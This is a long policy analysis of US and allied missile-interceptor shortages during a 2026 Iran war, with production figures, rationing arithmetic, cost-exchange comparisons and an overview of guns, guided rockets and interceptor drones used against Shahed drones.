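In January 2026, weeks before the war, the Pentagon agreed with Lockheed Martin to raise PAC-3 MSE production from 620 to 2,000 a year and THAAD production from 96 to 400, both over seven years. Congress had not fully funded either agreement by March. In June, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a seven-year award for THAAD. In July, the Pentagon signed a $58.6 billion deal for more than 10,000 PAC-3 MSEs between 2026 and 2032, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US strikes $58.6 billion Patriot missile deal as stockpile falls*. Lockheed Martin (2026) described that award as "undefinitized", which means work can start before the two sides settle the final terms.

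Most of these interceptors will be built after 2028. If annual output rises linearly from 650 in 2026 to 2,000 in 2030 and then stays there, Lockheed will build about 10,600 by the end of 2032, which fits the contract, but fewer than 3,000 of them by the end of 2028.

| | Patriot PAC-3 | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| US stock before the war (CSIS) | about 2,330 | about 452 |
| US stock in late July 2026 (CSIS) | 760–830 | 234–278 |
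| Output in 2026, all customers | 600–650 | 96 |
| Planned output | 2,000 a year | 400 a year |
| US request for fiscal year 2027 | 3,203 | 857 |
| First deliveries from that request | May 2029 | mid-2029 |

After Congress approves the money, the Pentagon usually takes several months to sign a contract. The first missile used to arrive about 24 months later, but it now takes 36 months or more because manufacturers' order books are full. The rest of the batch takes another year to arrive. CSIS estimates that the whole process takes about 52 months, although Park expects the PAC-3s requested for fiscal year 2027 to start arriving sooner.

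Output is low partly because past orders were small. The United States bought an average of 225 Patriot interceptors a year over the past decade, and a company has little reason to maintain a factory that can build 2,000. Expanding production now requires new tools, buildings and workers. Lockheed plans to invest up to $9 billion in its plants in Alabama and Arkansas by 2030 and hire more than 1,000 people.

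Suppliers of PAC-3 parts have to expand too. Every PAC-3 needs a rocket motor and a seeker to find the target, so a shortage of either can delay the missile. In August the Pentagon signed agreements to create a second source of Patriot rocket motors and expand production of ignition safety devices (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*). L3Harris, which makes rocket motors, received a $4.7 billion deal in September (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). Boeing then won a contract to build more seekers (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026, *Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output*).

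These deals increase production capacity, but they don't immediately increase deliveries. Park writes that the problem now is time, not money. The administration has asked for $95 billion for munitions in the 2027 budget and another $21 billion in a war supplement, but even if Congress approves all of it, the factories will take years to catch up.

In May, Park estimated that the United States would need three years or more to return to its prewar Patriot and THAAD stocks, and it has used more Patriots since. Replacing the roughly 1,500 Patriots it had lost by late July would take more than four and a half years if American forces received half of today's output, or a little over two years if they received all of it. How quickly the United States recovers therefore depends partly on how long other countries wait for their Patriots. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, warned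 before the war that the shortage of missile defense munitions would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*.

### How defenders ration interceptors

A defender that is running low on interceptors can fire fewer at each incoming weapon. Suppose the country that has 400 interceptors and faces 20 missiles a day has a 0.8 probability of destroying a missile with each interceptor it fires. The table compares three ways of firing.

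| Firing plan for each missile | Days until empty | Missiles that get through in a 10-day war | Missiles that get through in a 20-day war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at once | 10 | 8 | 208 |
| One, look, one | about 17 | 8 | 80 |
| One only | 20 | 40 | 80 |

Firing two interceptors at once at each missile is much better than firing one if the war ends after 10 days, but much worse if it lasts 20, because no interceptors are left for the second half. A commander has to choose without knowing how long the war will last. Firing one interceptor, then a second only if the first misses, does as well as the better of the other two plans in either case, but a battery in the nearer Gulf states may not have time to check the result and fire again.

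Park expects shortages to push the United States and its partners into taking more risks with interceptions. They can also let less dangerous weapons through, as Israel did, or save the best interceptors for targets that need them. The Pentagon recently ordered $441 million worth of older PAC-2 interceptors, its first such purchase in 30 years. PAC-2s can stop aircraft and drones, which leaves more PAC-3s for ballistic missiles. Cheaper weapons, covered in a later section, could take over more of the drone defense.

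Shortages can also affect decisions about whether to fight. On 25 July the New York Times reported that President Trump had shelved plans to escalate against Iran partly because interceptor stocks were low, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026). Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who works on CSIS's estimates, told ABC News that stocks were probably one element in the decision to pause the bombing, though not the only one. He also said the United States could still return to full-scale war with Iran. CSIS had similarly found in April that US forces had enough munitions for any plausible course of that war and that the greater danger lay in future wars.

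### Ukraine and Europe wait in the same line

Commanders can also move interceptors from one region to another, which leaves fewer in the first. During the war, the United States may have moved parts of its THAAD system from South Korea to the Middle East, and it sent Patriot missiles there from Europe. In August an American defense official in Europe called the resulting shortage "beyond critical" in AP's *US Patriot missile stocks in Europe are ‘beyond critical’* (2026). The official said that US forces in Europe could not stop a sustained ballistic missile attack and would have only "very limited" ability to stop a single missile.

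A NATO official, also anonymous, confirmed that American and NATO forces in Europe had few Patriots. NATO's military spokesman, Colonel Martin O'Donnell, said it was "simply not the case" that the number was beyond critical, and Parnell called claims of US munitions shortages false. Both spokesmen have reason to reassure the public and to hide any weakness from Russia. The anonymous officials may have wanted to press for more missiles, but their account fits the known transfers and CSIS's estimates. A serious shortage therefore seems likely, even if "beyond critical" overstates it.

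Ukraine has the most immediate problem, because Russia is already firing ballistic missiles at it and Kyiv says only Patriots can stop the most advanced ones. CSIS estimates that Ukraine has received more than 600 Patriot interceptors from all its allies since 2022. The United States used about two and a half times as many against Iran in five months. By the end of July, Washington had held up deliveries to Ukraine and postponed Switzerland's until 2032 to supply American forces and Gulf customers first. AP reported in August that more Russian ballistic missiles were getting through.

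Seventeen other countries use Patriot. Since 2020, US allies and partners have ordered nearly 1,900 PAC-3 MSEs, almost three years of Lockheed's current output, though some have already arrived. The queue for THAAD interceptors is shorter but moves more slowly. Saudi Arabia ordered 360 in 2017 and is still waiting for some. Park reports that the United States apparently moved its own THAAD orders ahead of its allies' orders to get deliveries in 2026.

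More factories could eventually ease the competition. Lockheed has considered making PAC-3s in Germany, probably with the local company Diehl (Sprenger 2026, *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*). There are also plans for Ukraine to build Patriot interceptors under license. But the US ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, says these are "not going to solve this winter's problem" (Furlong, *US NATO Envoy Whitaker Warns Patriot Shortage*). The European alternative is SAMP/T, a French-Italian system. Its current version has a shorter range than Patriot, and as of August no one had used the upgraded version in combat.

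### A war with China

American planners also want to keep interceptors for a possible war with China, which has far more missiles than Iran. In August the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, estimated that such a war would require 19,370 PAC-3 MSEs and 5,525 THAAD interceptors. The July stocks would cover about 4 percent of each. At 2,000 a year, Lockheed would need almost ten years to build 19,370 PAC-3 MSEs.

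This gap existed before the Iran war, which made it worse. The prewar Patriot stock would have met only about 12 percent of Heritage's estimate, and the THAAD stock about 8 percent.

Heritage's totals depend heavily on its assumptions, including three interceptors for each incoming missile, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. No Longer Has Enough Interceptors to Deter China*. Heritage calculated how much three changes would reduce the demand:

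| Change | PAC-3 MSEs needed | THAAD interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19,370 | 5,525 |
| Strike missile forces on the Chinese mainland from the start | 9,685 | 2,762 |
| Fire fewer interceptors at each missile | 15,145 | 3,120 |
| Use naval interceptors for some targets | 18,115 | 4,937 |
| All three | 7,082 | 1,394 |

Strikes on the mainland save the most Patriots, just as strikes on Iran's launchers left Israel and the Gulf states with fewer missiles to stop. But attacking the territory of a nuclear-armed country could widen the war. Firing fewer interceptors lets more missiles through, and Park points out that Navy ships are often too far away to protect a site on land. Even with all three changes, the United States would need about nine times as many PAC-3s as it had in July.

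Bombs are plentiful, but CSIS sees no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Standard Missiles against ballistic missiles. US officials reject the idea that they are unprepared, and one quoted in CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* said that the country had "no shortage of munitions", which may be true of bombs. Heritage's estimate also leaves out any second war, so interceptors for the Gulf or Europe would come on top of the 19,370.

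## Comparing the cost of attack and defense

Defenders can run short of money as well as interceptors. News accounts of these wars often sum up the problem by comparing the price of a Patriot interceptor with that of a Shahed drone. That comparison is useful for some decisions but misleading for others, and the Shahed's price is very uncertain.

### What the weapons cost

American prices are the best documented because Congress has to approve the spending. The Department of War's *FY 2027 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* lists $905 million for 194 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in fiscal year 2025, or about $4.7 million each. Prices for Iranian weapons are outsiders' estimates. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* collects several estimates for the Shahed drone. *Burn Rate* (Cicurel 2025) gives prices for Iran's ballistic missiles and for the interceptors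 that Israel and the United States fired at them in June 2025.

| Weapon | Estimated price each | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 or Geran-2 drone | $20,000–50,000 (CSIS); $50,000–70,000 (Cicurel) | Mostly estimates for the Russian version |
| Iranian short-range ballistic missile | $150,000–3.5 million (Cicurel) | Depends on the type |
| Iranian medium-range ballistic missile | $250,000 (Emad), $5 million (Ghadr), $8 million (Khorramshahr-4) (Cicurel) | Nobody knows how many of each type Iran fired |
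| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.7 million (Cicurel); $4.4–4.7 million (Department of War) | The higher figures include some support costs |
| THAAD interceptor | $12.7 million (Cicurel); $13.3–15.4 million (Department of War) | The higher figures include some support costs |
| Arrow-2 or Arrow-3 | $2–3 million (Cicurel) | No public budget figure |
| Iron Dome interceptor | roughly $40,000–100,000 | Widely quoted press estimates |

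Large orders don't make the American interceptors much cheaper. The Pentagon's 2027 request is for about 16 times as many PAC-3s as it bought in 2025, but the average price falls by only 7 percent.

Estimates of the Shahed's cost differ partly because analysts made them at different times and in different ways. An Israeli missile expert suggested $20,000 to $30,000 in January 2023. A British analyst who had inspected the parts of a captured drone put the cost closer to $80,000, and Forbes Ukraine used $50,000. CSIS chose $35,000, halfway between the lowest estimate and the Forbes figure. All the estimates date from early in the war, before Russia expanded production and simplified the design. For example, one drone that Ukraine brought down in late 2024 had an engine with no starter.

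A drone's cost also depends on whether Russia buys it from Iran or makes it itself. UNITED24 Media's *From $300K to $70K* cites leaked documents showing that Russia at first paid Iran more than $370,000 per drone, and that the price fell to about $193,000 for an order of 6,000. Ukrainian military intelligence later put the cost of making one in Russia at about $70,000. The Kyiv Independent says that estimates may leave out soldiers' pay and changes made in the field, and that decoys make the cost of a whole raid even harder to work out.

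Iran's own costs may be far lower. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) points out that the US military puts the cost of LUCAS, its version of the Shahed, at $35,000, even though American wages are higher and LUCAS has better electronics. An academic in Tehran asked around and got a figure of about $4,000. The article also estimates a cost of $7,000 per Shahed, based on similar tractors that cost about five times as much to build in the United States as in Iran. The $4,000 figure is hearsay, and the $7,000 estimate doesn't account for a drone needing more imported electronics than a tractor. Iran's weak currency also makes anything built there look cheap in dollars. Still, it's hard to see why Iran would pay as much as the United States for a simpler drone.

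The missile prices also look odd. The Emad is priced at a twentieth of the Ghadr, even though it is a more accurate version of the same missile.

### The price ratio

A crew that fires two $4 million Patriot missiles at a $35,000 drone spends $8 million, about 230 times the price of the drone. The ratio would be about 114 to 1 if the drone cost $70,000, and over 1,100 to 1 if it cost $7,000.

This ratio is useful for choosing between two weapons that could both stop the drone, but not for deciding whether to stop it at all, which depends on the value of the drone's target.

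The ratio of defense cost to attack cost can be very uncertain, even for a well-documented engagement. On 23 June 2025, American crews at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar fired about 30 Patriot interceptors, worth $111 million, at 14 Iranian missiles. Cicurel estimates that those missiles cost between $2.1 million and $49 million in total, depending on their type. By this estimate, the defenders spent between 2 and 53 times as much as Iran.

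Some published cost-exchange ratios use the value of the target, not the amount the defender spent trying to stop the attack. ORF Middle East, for example, gives a ratio of more than 30,000 to 1 for $30,000 drones that reportedly disabled a $1 billion THAAD radar, which is the value of the radar divided by the price of one drone.

### Cost at the margin

Over several years both sides can buy more weapons, so it matters which can do so more cheaply. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior arms control adviser, made this a test for missile defense in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarizes the plan behind the speech, which was to cut nuclear arsenals deeply and rely increasingly on non-nuclear defenses.

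Nitze said that new defenses had to survive an attack and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defenses had to cost the United States less than it would cost the Soviet Union to add enough missiles to overcome them. Otherwise, the Soviets could build more missiles, and both countries would spend more without becoming any safer.

We can apply Nitze's test to the power station from earlier, where 100 interceptors with a kill probability of 0.8 let through an average of two weapons out of 50. If the weapons are drones that cost $35,000 each, the attacker can add another 50 for $1.75 million. To keep the expected number of hits at two, the defender then needs about 263 interceptors, because it has to fire three at some of the drones instead of two. At $4 million each, the extra 163 interceptors cost about $650 million, or roughly 370 times what the attacker spent on the extra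 drones. Firing two interceptors at each added drone would cost only about 230 times as much as the drones, but it would let more of them through.

To pass the test, the defender would need interceptors that worked just as well and cost less than about $10,700 each. Patriots will never be that cheap, but ORF Middle East reports prices of $800 to $3,000 for Ukraine's interceptor drones.

For ballistic missiles, the cost comparison depends on the type of missile. Two Arrow interceptors cost $4–6 million, about the same as one Ghadr missile but 16 to 24 times as much as one Emad. Danny Citrinowicz, an Israeli specialist on Iran quoted by the Michigan radio station WHMI, says an Iranian missile may cost only a few hundred thousand dollars and is quicker to build than an interceptor.

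Cost comparisons can also change over time. In 1985, a Soviet source claimed that countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* replied that technology and costs keep changing, and that the cost-exchange ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose the shield.

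Defenders can also raise the attacker's costs. CSIS found that about 10 percent of Russia's Shaheds reached their targets, so Russia spent about $350,000 on drones for each target it struck. If Ukraine halved that share to 5 percent, the cost per target would double to $700,000. Russia's most cost-effective missile, the Kh-22, cost about $1 million per target struck but delivered 20 times as much explosive as a Shahed.

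Striking launchers limits the size of a missile salvo and also raises the attacker's costs. CFR's *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* cites the unfavorable price ratio as a reason the United States gave such high priority to attacking Iran's ability to launch.

### Damage averted

To decide whether to fire at a particular weapon, a crew needs to compare the cost of firing with the damage it would prevent. Firing is worthwhile if

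damage from a hit × chance of a hit if nobody fires × chance that the shots stop the weapon > cost of the shots.

Suppose a weapon would hit its target 80 percent of the time if the defender didn't fire, and two $4 million interceptors together have a 96 percent chance of stopping it. Firing both lowers the chance of a hit by 0.8 × 0.96, or about 77 percentage points. Firing them is worth the $8 million if a hit would do more than about $10.4 million of damage ($8 million ÷ 0.768).

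Most of that benefit comes from the first interceptor. It lowers the chance of a hit from 80 percent to 16 percent, so it is worth firing if a hit would cost more than $6.25 million. The second lowers the chance from 16 percent to about 3 percent, so firing it at the same time is worthwhile only if a hit would cost more than about $31 million. If a hit would do $20 million of damage, firing two interceptors at once is better than firing none, but firing one is better still. If the crew has time to see that the first shot missed, the threshold for firing again is also $6.25 million.

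Many military and industrial targets are worth more than this. The one missile that got through at Al Udeid damaged a $15 million communications dome, which would have justified firing one Patriot interceptor but not two at once. The strike on the Fifth Fleet's headquarters did about $200 million in damage, which would have justified firing two.

The price of the incoming weapon isn't part of this calculation, so a $7,000 drone and a $70,000 drone warrant the same response if they would do the same damage.

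### The UAE's first two days

The UAE's defense ministry counted 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and 541 drones between the start of the war on 28 February 2026 and the afternoon of 1 March, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 165 ballistic, two cruise missiles, 541 drones* (2026). The ministry said it had shot down 152 of the ballistic missiles, both cruise missiles and 506 of the drones, and that 21 drones had struck civilian targets.

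Kelly Grieco, an air power specialist at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, used these counts in a widely quoted cost estimate. The table gives Grieco's calculation as reproduced in Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense*, but with ratios for every combination of the high and low estimates.

| | Iran's spending | The UAE's spending | UAE spending per $1 of Iran's |
|---|---|---|---|
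| Ballistic missiles | 165 at $1–2 million = $165–330 million | 152 × 2 Patriots at $4–5 million = $1.2–1.5 billion | about $4–9 |
| Drones | 541 at $20,000–50,000 = $11–27 million | 506 at $500,000–1.5 million = $253–759 million | about $9–70 |
| Total, with cruise missiles | $177–360 million | $1.45–2.28 billion | about $4–13 |

Grieco's own ratio for drones is $20 to $28 spent on defense for every $1 that Iran spent. It pairs the low estimates with each other and the high estimates with each other, but a low price for a Shahed doesn't imply a low price for the interceptor, so the real range is much wider. Anadolu's *Cost asymmetry in Gulf air defense exposes long-term sustainability risks* used the next day's counts and reached similar totals, $1.31–2.61 billion for the UAE and $194–391 million for Iran.

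These calculations use official counts of weapons but assumed costs for the UAE. Nobody outside the UAE knows how many interceptors its crews fired at each missile, or how many drones they shot down with guns and aircraft instead of missiles.

The UAE was failing Nitze's test because each extra missile that Iran bought for $1–2 million would require two more PAC-3s, which together now cost about $9 million to replace.

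The cost of defense can also be compared with the damage it averts. If 80 percent of the weapons that the UAE shot down would otherwise have hit something, its missile defense broke even at an average of $10–12.5 million of damage per hit, and its drone defense at only $0.6–1.9 million. Drone defense was therefore easier to justify, despite its worse price ratio. A Shahed that hit a fuel tank or a parked airliner could easily do $2 million of damage, though one that hit an empty warehouse might not.

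The costs kept growing. *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, by Fainberg and Fadlon, gives official totals of 537 ballistic missiles and 2,256 drones intercepted by the ceasefire on 8 April. At Grieco's prices, intercepting them would have cost $5.4–8.8 billion, or 1–1.6 percent of the UAE's annual output of roughly $550 billion. The true cost may be lower, because these totals closely match the ministry's counts of weapons "dealt with", a looser category than "intercepted".

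Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reports that defenders across the Gulf had used at least 2,400 interceptors by 30 March. If they were all PAC-3s, replacing them would cost about $11 billion.

### Israel in June 2025

In the June 2025 war, the price ratio was much more favorable to the defenders. Cicurel estimates that Iran's 574 missiles cost $1.1–6.6 billion and that Israel and the United States spent $1.48–1.58 billion on interceptors. On those figures, the defenders spent between $0.20 and $1.40 for every $1 Iran spent. The ratio was better partly because Iran used ballistic missiles, which cost far more than drones, and partly because the defenders could ignore missiles heading for open ground.

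Both totals have problems, however. The upper estimate for Iran comes from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who claimed that Iran's attack with 200 missiles in October 2024 had cost it $2.3 billion. That is $11.5 million per missile, more than the price of a Khorramshahr-4. Cicurel suggests that the figure includes fuel and maintenance, but Netanyahu also had a political interest in making Iran's losses sound large. The other estimates assume different mixes of Emads and Ghadrs. The most expensive mix, with two Ghadrs for every Emad, comes to about $2.0 billion at Cicurel's prices, but the study gives $2.5 billion. If nearly all the missiles were Emads, Iran would have spent only about $150 million.

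The interceptor total is almost certainly too low. It leaves out the interceptors that US Navy ships fired, and it relies on videos filmed by a photographer in Amman, Jordan. Arms Control Wonk's *Exhaustion and Inflection* counted the interceptors in those videos, including 39 THAADs and 34 Arrow-3s. Cicurel then scaled the counts up to the whole war and arrived at 92 THAADs.

JINSA's team later raised the THAAD figure to about 150, according to Jewish Insider's *Findings From the 12-Day War*. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* cites reports of over 150 THAADs and about 80 of the Navy's SM-3s. The Pentagon now pays about $16 million for the cheaper of the two SM-3 types it is buying. Adding the 80 SM-3s at that price, along with the additional THAADs, brings the total to about $3.5 billion.

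| | Cicurel's totals | With listed missile prices and later interceptor counts |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's missiles | $1.1–6.6 billion | $1.1–2.0 billion |
| Interceptors | $1.48–1.58 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Defenders' spending per $1 of Iran's | about $0.20–1.40 | about $1.80–3.20 |
| Damage averted, minus the cost of interceptors | $13.4–13.5 billion | about $11.5 billion |

The last row relies on an estimate by Israel's defense ministry that interceptions prevented $15 billion in property damage. The ministry has an interest in a high number because it develops and buys Israel's defenses. But even if the true figure were a quarter as large, the defense would still have roughly paid for itself, without counting the lives it saved.

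Cicurel concludes that the war probably cost Iran more than it cost Israel or the United States. That now looks doubtful in dollars spent on missiles and interceptors, but it still holds as a share of each economy. Iran's missiles cost at least 0.25 percent of its annual output, while Israel's Arrow interceptors cost about 0.05 percent of its own, and the United States paid for most of the rest.

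### What the totals leave out

These totals cover little besides missiles, but defenders also pay for radars and crews, even if they never fire a missile. The Department of War has requested $2.8 billion for 12 new Patriot radars, their spare parts and upgrades to existing equipment. Each THAAD battery needs about 95 soldiers.

Suppose a battery's radar, launchers and command post cost $400 million and last 20 years, and its crew costs $12 million a year. The total is $32 million a year, which adds $320,000 to the cost of each shot if the battery fires 100 interceptors in a year, but $8 million if it fires only four. These costs therefore matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to buy a battery for a site that may never come under attack, though they should hardly matter to a crew deciding whether to fire.

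Aircraft add to the cost of defense. Fainberg and Fadlon report that UAE fighter jets and Apache helicopters also hunted Iranian drones. If two fighters patrol for four hours at $30,000 per flight hour each, the patrol costs $240,000 in flight time, even if they find no drones. If they shoot down four with their guns, that is $60,000 per drone, which may be more than the drones cost.

The attacker's totals leave out launchers and factories. Israel destroyed about 250 Iranian launchers in June 2025, many of them just after they had fired. Cicurel could not find a price for the launchers. Rebuilding the launchers and factories may cost Iran more than the missiles did.

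But if those losses count as a cost of Iran's attacks, the bombing should also count as a cost of defense. The Pentagon reportedly told Congress that the first six days of the 2026 war had cost $11.3 billion, a figure that leaves out the buildup before the war, repairs to bases and the replacement of lost equipment. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*, which cites that figure, puts the cost at $16.5 billion by the twelfth day.

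Some damage happens even when interceptions succeed. Cicurel writes that high interception rates did not keep oil below $100 a barrel or persuade shipping companies to keep sailing through the Strait of Hormuz. Estimates of damage averted should count only the losses that interceptors can prevent.

### Does the ratio matter?

Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defense officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that people should compare an interceptor's cost with the loss it prevents, not with the cost of the weapon it destroys. A $4 million PAC-3 interceptor is cheap if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer. Mitchell accepts that using one against a $500 drone is unsustainable, and wants more cheap weapons for shooting down drones. The risk is that governments will apply the same reasoning to ballistic missiles, which cheap weapons can't stop.

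Mitchell also argues that the ratio leaves out what air defenses deter. Long-range interceptors keep enemy bombers away, so the enemy has to rely on missiles and drones launched from a distance. Nobody sees the attacks that were deterred, so they don't appear in any cost comparison.

Iran's experience supports this. FPRI describes how its air defenses failed in June 2025 and how much Israel's strategy depended on controlling the air. Once aircraft can fly safely over a country, they can drop bombs that are far cheaper than long-range missiles and carry much larger warheads than a Shahed. But deterrence is hard to quantify, because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the defenses. Deterrence is also a reason to save interceptors, since a battery that has used up its missiles on drones is less of a threat to bombers.

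That is close to the main reply to Mitchell. Grieco points out in Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* (2026) that Israel, the Gulf states and the United States all depend largely on the same overstretched American production lines. Fainberg and Fadlon credit the UAE's defenses with keeping its economy running, but warn that those defenses increasingly depend on supplies from abroad. The United States approved an $8.46 billion emergency package for the UAE in March.

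So far, running out of interceptors has been a more immediate danger than running out of money. Outside the Beltway argues that the United States, Israel and their partners can afford the expense. Poorer countries might not be able to. ORF Middle East notes that Bahrain and Oman, which probably have the Gulf's smallest defense budgets, also have the least varied defenses.

A commander can account for both sides of this argument by adding a charge for scarcity to the price of each interceptor. Suppose firing one now adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the battery will later have nothing left to fire at a missile that would do $200 million of damage. An interceptor saved for that missile would prevent $128 million of damage on average ($200 million × 0.8 × 0.8), so the 10-point increase in risk adds $12.8 million to the interceptor's $4 million price. The damage needed to justify a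 single shot then rises from $6.25 million to about $26 million. A commander with full depots should therefore fire a Patriot at a drone heading for a $15 million building, but one who is running low should use something cheaper or let the drone hit.

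## Guns, guided rockets and interceptor drones

A large missile battery can fail against cheap drones even when it hits nearly all of them. Jack Watling writes in RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* that Ukraine lost its first Patriot system when 75 Shaheds attacked it one after another. The defenders shot down 73, but the attack damaged the Patriot. Guns, guided rockets and small drones that hunt other drones are meant to shoot down drones like these, so that crews can save Patriots for incoming missiles.

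### Guns

A radar-directed gun uses radar to measure a drone's position and speed, and a computer to predict where the drone will be when the shells arrive. The American C-RAM uses a 20 mm naval gun that fires up to 75 rounds a second and reaches about 2 km. Larger 35 mm guns, such as those on the German Gepard, reach about 4 km.

A gun's short reach leaves little time to fire. A propeller drone flying straight at a gun with a 2 km reach is in range for 40 seconds, while a jet drone at 400 km/h is in range for 18. If the gun needs 10 seconds for each target, it can engage four propeller drones that arrive together, but only one jet drone.

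*Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026), a guest commentary published by the London defense think tank RUSI, estimated how much ammunition the United States, Israel and their partners used in 16 days at the start of the 2026 war. Their guns fired about 509,500 rounds, which cost about $25 million, while their missile interceptors cost at least $19 billion. The figures come from a ledger kept by the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines.

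The ledger gives a cost per round of about $49, but the cost per kill can't be calculated from it because it doesn't show how many drones the guns destroyed. Each kill cost $50,000 in ammunition if the guns shot down 500 drones, or $250,000 if they shot down 100. A four-second C-RAM burst uses 300 rounds and costs about $15,000, so if half the bursts hit, the ammunition costs about $30,000 per drone.

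Gun ammunition also competes with missiles for materials. Amoah and colleagues calculate that replacing those rounds would take almost 4,000 kg of tungsten, and China controls more than 80 percent of world tungsten production. The propellant and explosives come from the same American plants that supply missile makers.

Ukraine's simplest guns are heavy machine guns mounted on trucks, with searchlights. They worked well at first, according to Watling, but required about 50,000 people. Russia responded by flying Shaheds as high as 13,000 feet (4 km), beyond the machine guns' range. When Ukraine began intercepting them at that height with drones and cut back its gun teams, Russia returned to flying low.

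Faster drones can cut a gun team's time to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. Kyiv has responded by installing more than 12 automated heavy machine gun turrets, as UNITED24 Media's *Kyiv Rolls Out 12+ .50-Cal Turrets to Hunt Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones* reports. Ukraine's defense ministry says gun turrets brought down dozens of drones over the city in a month, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*.

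### Laser-guided rockets

The best-known guided rocket for this job is the American APKWS, an ordinary 70 mm rocket with a laser-guidance kit. A pilot keeps a laser pointed at the drone, and the rocket steers toward the reflected light. Estimates usually put the price at $25,000 to $40,000 per rocket, far less than an air-to-air missile costs. A fighter can carry dozens of the rockets but only a handful of missiles. The rockets have a range of only a few kilometers, but the aircraft can fly to the drones.

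Flight time can account for most of the cost of shooting down a drone. In the patrol from the previous section, flight time for two fighters cost $240,000. If they destroy four drones with $30,000 rockets that hit 80 percent of the time, each kill costs about $98,000. If they find and destroy 20 drones, the cost per kill falls to about $50,000.

Cloud, fog and dust can block the laser, and the pilot has to hold it on one drone until the rocket hits. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* reports that demand from the Middle East and Europe has already strained supply. Hunting drones from the air can also be dangerous, because some drones carry anti-aircraft missiles. Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that has shot down drones armed this way.

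### Interceptor drones

Ukraine uses two types of interceptor drone. Fixed-wing models fly at only 160–180 km/h but can stay up for more than an hour, which suits them to hunting slow reconnaissance drones. They need a catapult and about 15 minutes of preparation. Multicopters such as the Sting, which crews use against Shaheds, take off vertically within a minute and reach 350–400 km/h, but their batteries run down quickly.

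A Sting costs $2,000 to $2,500, according to Al Majalla's *Drones vs interceptors*. President Volodymyr Zelensky has given a range of $3,000 to $5,000 for Ukrainian interceptors, C4ISRNET (2026) reports. Merops, an American system that Ukraine also uses, costs around $10,000 to $15,000 per interceptor, according to Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* (2026). The US military's Coyote, a radar-guided interceptor, costs $125,000, according to the same article.

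#### One engagement

Ukrainska Pravda describes how a crew of three or four uses a multicopter against a Shahed. The crew works in a zone covered by one radar, which detects the Shahed tens of kilometers away and measures its height. A control center that combines data from dozens of radars decides which crews respond. An engineer fits the explosive charge, a technician prepares the drone, and the pilot launches it.

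The interceptor then has to climb, which uses battery and time. Watling notes that the small racing-style drones Ukraine first tried could not climb fast enough to catch Shaheds reliably. The navigator follows both aircraft on radar and directs the pilot until the Shahed appears on the interceptor's camera.

In the last seconds, the pilot aims for the warhead in the Shahed's nose and detonates the interceptor's charge beside or just ahead of it. The pilot tries to destroy the Shahed in the air because one that loses control can still explode on the ground.

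Software can do some of this. The British-Ukrainian Octopus interceptor recognizes its target in the camera image and steers itself over the final stretch, which Watling says makes a hit much more likely. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a system that automates 95 percent of the process. The operator picks a target and orders the attack, and the software does the rest. Ukraine has tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region.

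Bower and Martire (2026), two American soldiers who took a Ukrainian course on another interceptor, the P1-SUN, call fully automated, push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality" for now. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, they explain that it relies on expensive radars and cameras and on AI models that are unreliable. They do expect software to help trained crews, which is closer to how Octopus works. Training those crews is difficult. Nearly half of Bower and Martire's class failed the initial flying test, although most of the students had just finished a three-week course.

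### Why speed matters

An interceptor chasing a drone from behind catches it after

time = gap ÷ (interceptor speed − drone speed).

Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones* gives the example of an interceptor flying at 310 km/h, starting 2 km behind a Shahed flying at 300 km/h. The interceptor would need 12 minutes and 62 km to catch up, and its battery would run out first.

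Crews therefore try to meet drones at an angle or head-on, according to Tech Wars. This lets an interceptor hit a faster drone, but the two approach each other so quickly that the pilot has very little time to aim.

The table assumes that a radar detects a drone 15 km from a site and flying straight toward it. A crew at the site launches a 350 km/h interceptor one minute later, and the interceptor's camera shows the drone from 500 m away. The calculation leaves out the interceptor's climb, so real results would be worse.

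| Speed of drone | Time to catch it from 2 km behind | Distance from the site when they meet head-on | Time to aim head-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h (propeller Shahed) | 44 seconds | 7.8 km | 3.4 seconds |
| 300 km/h | 2 min 24 s | 5.4 km | 2.8 seconds |
| 400 km/h (typical jet drone) | never | 3.9 km | 2.4 seconds |
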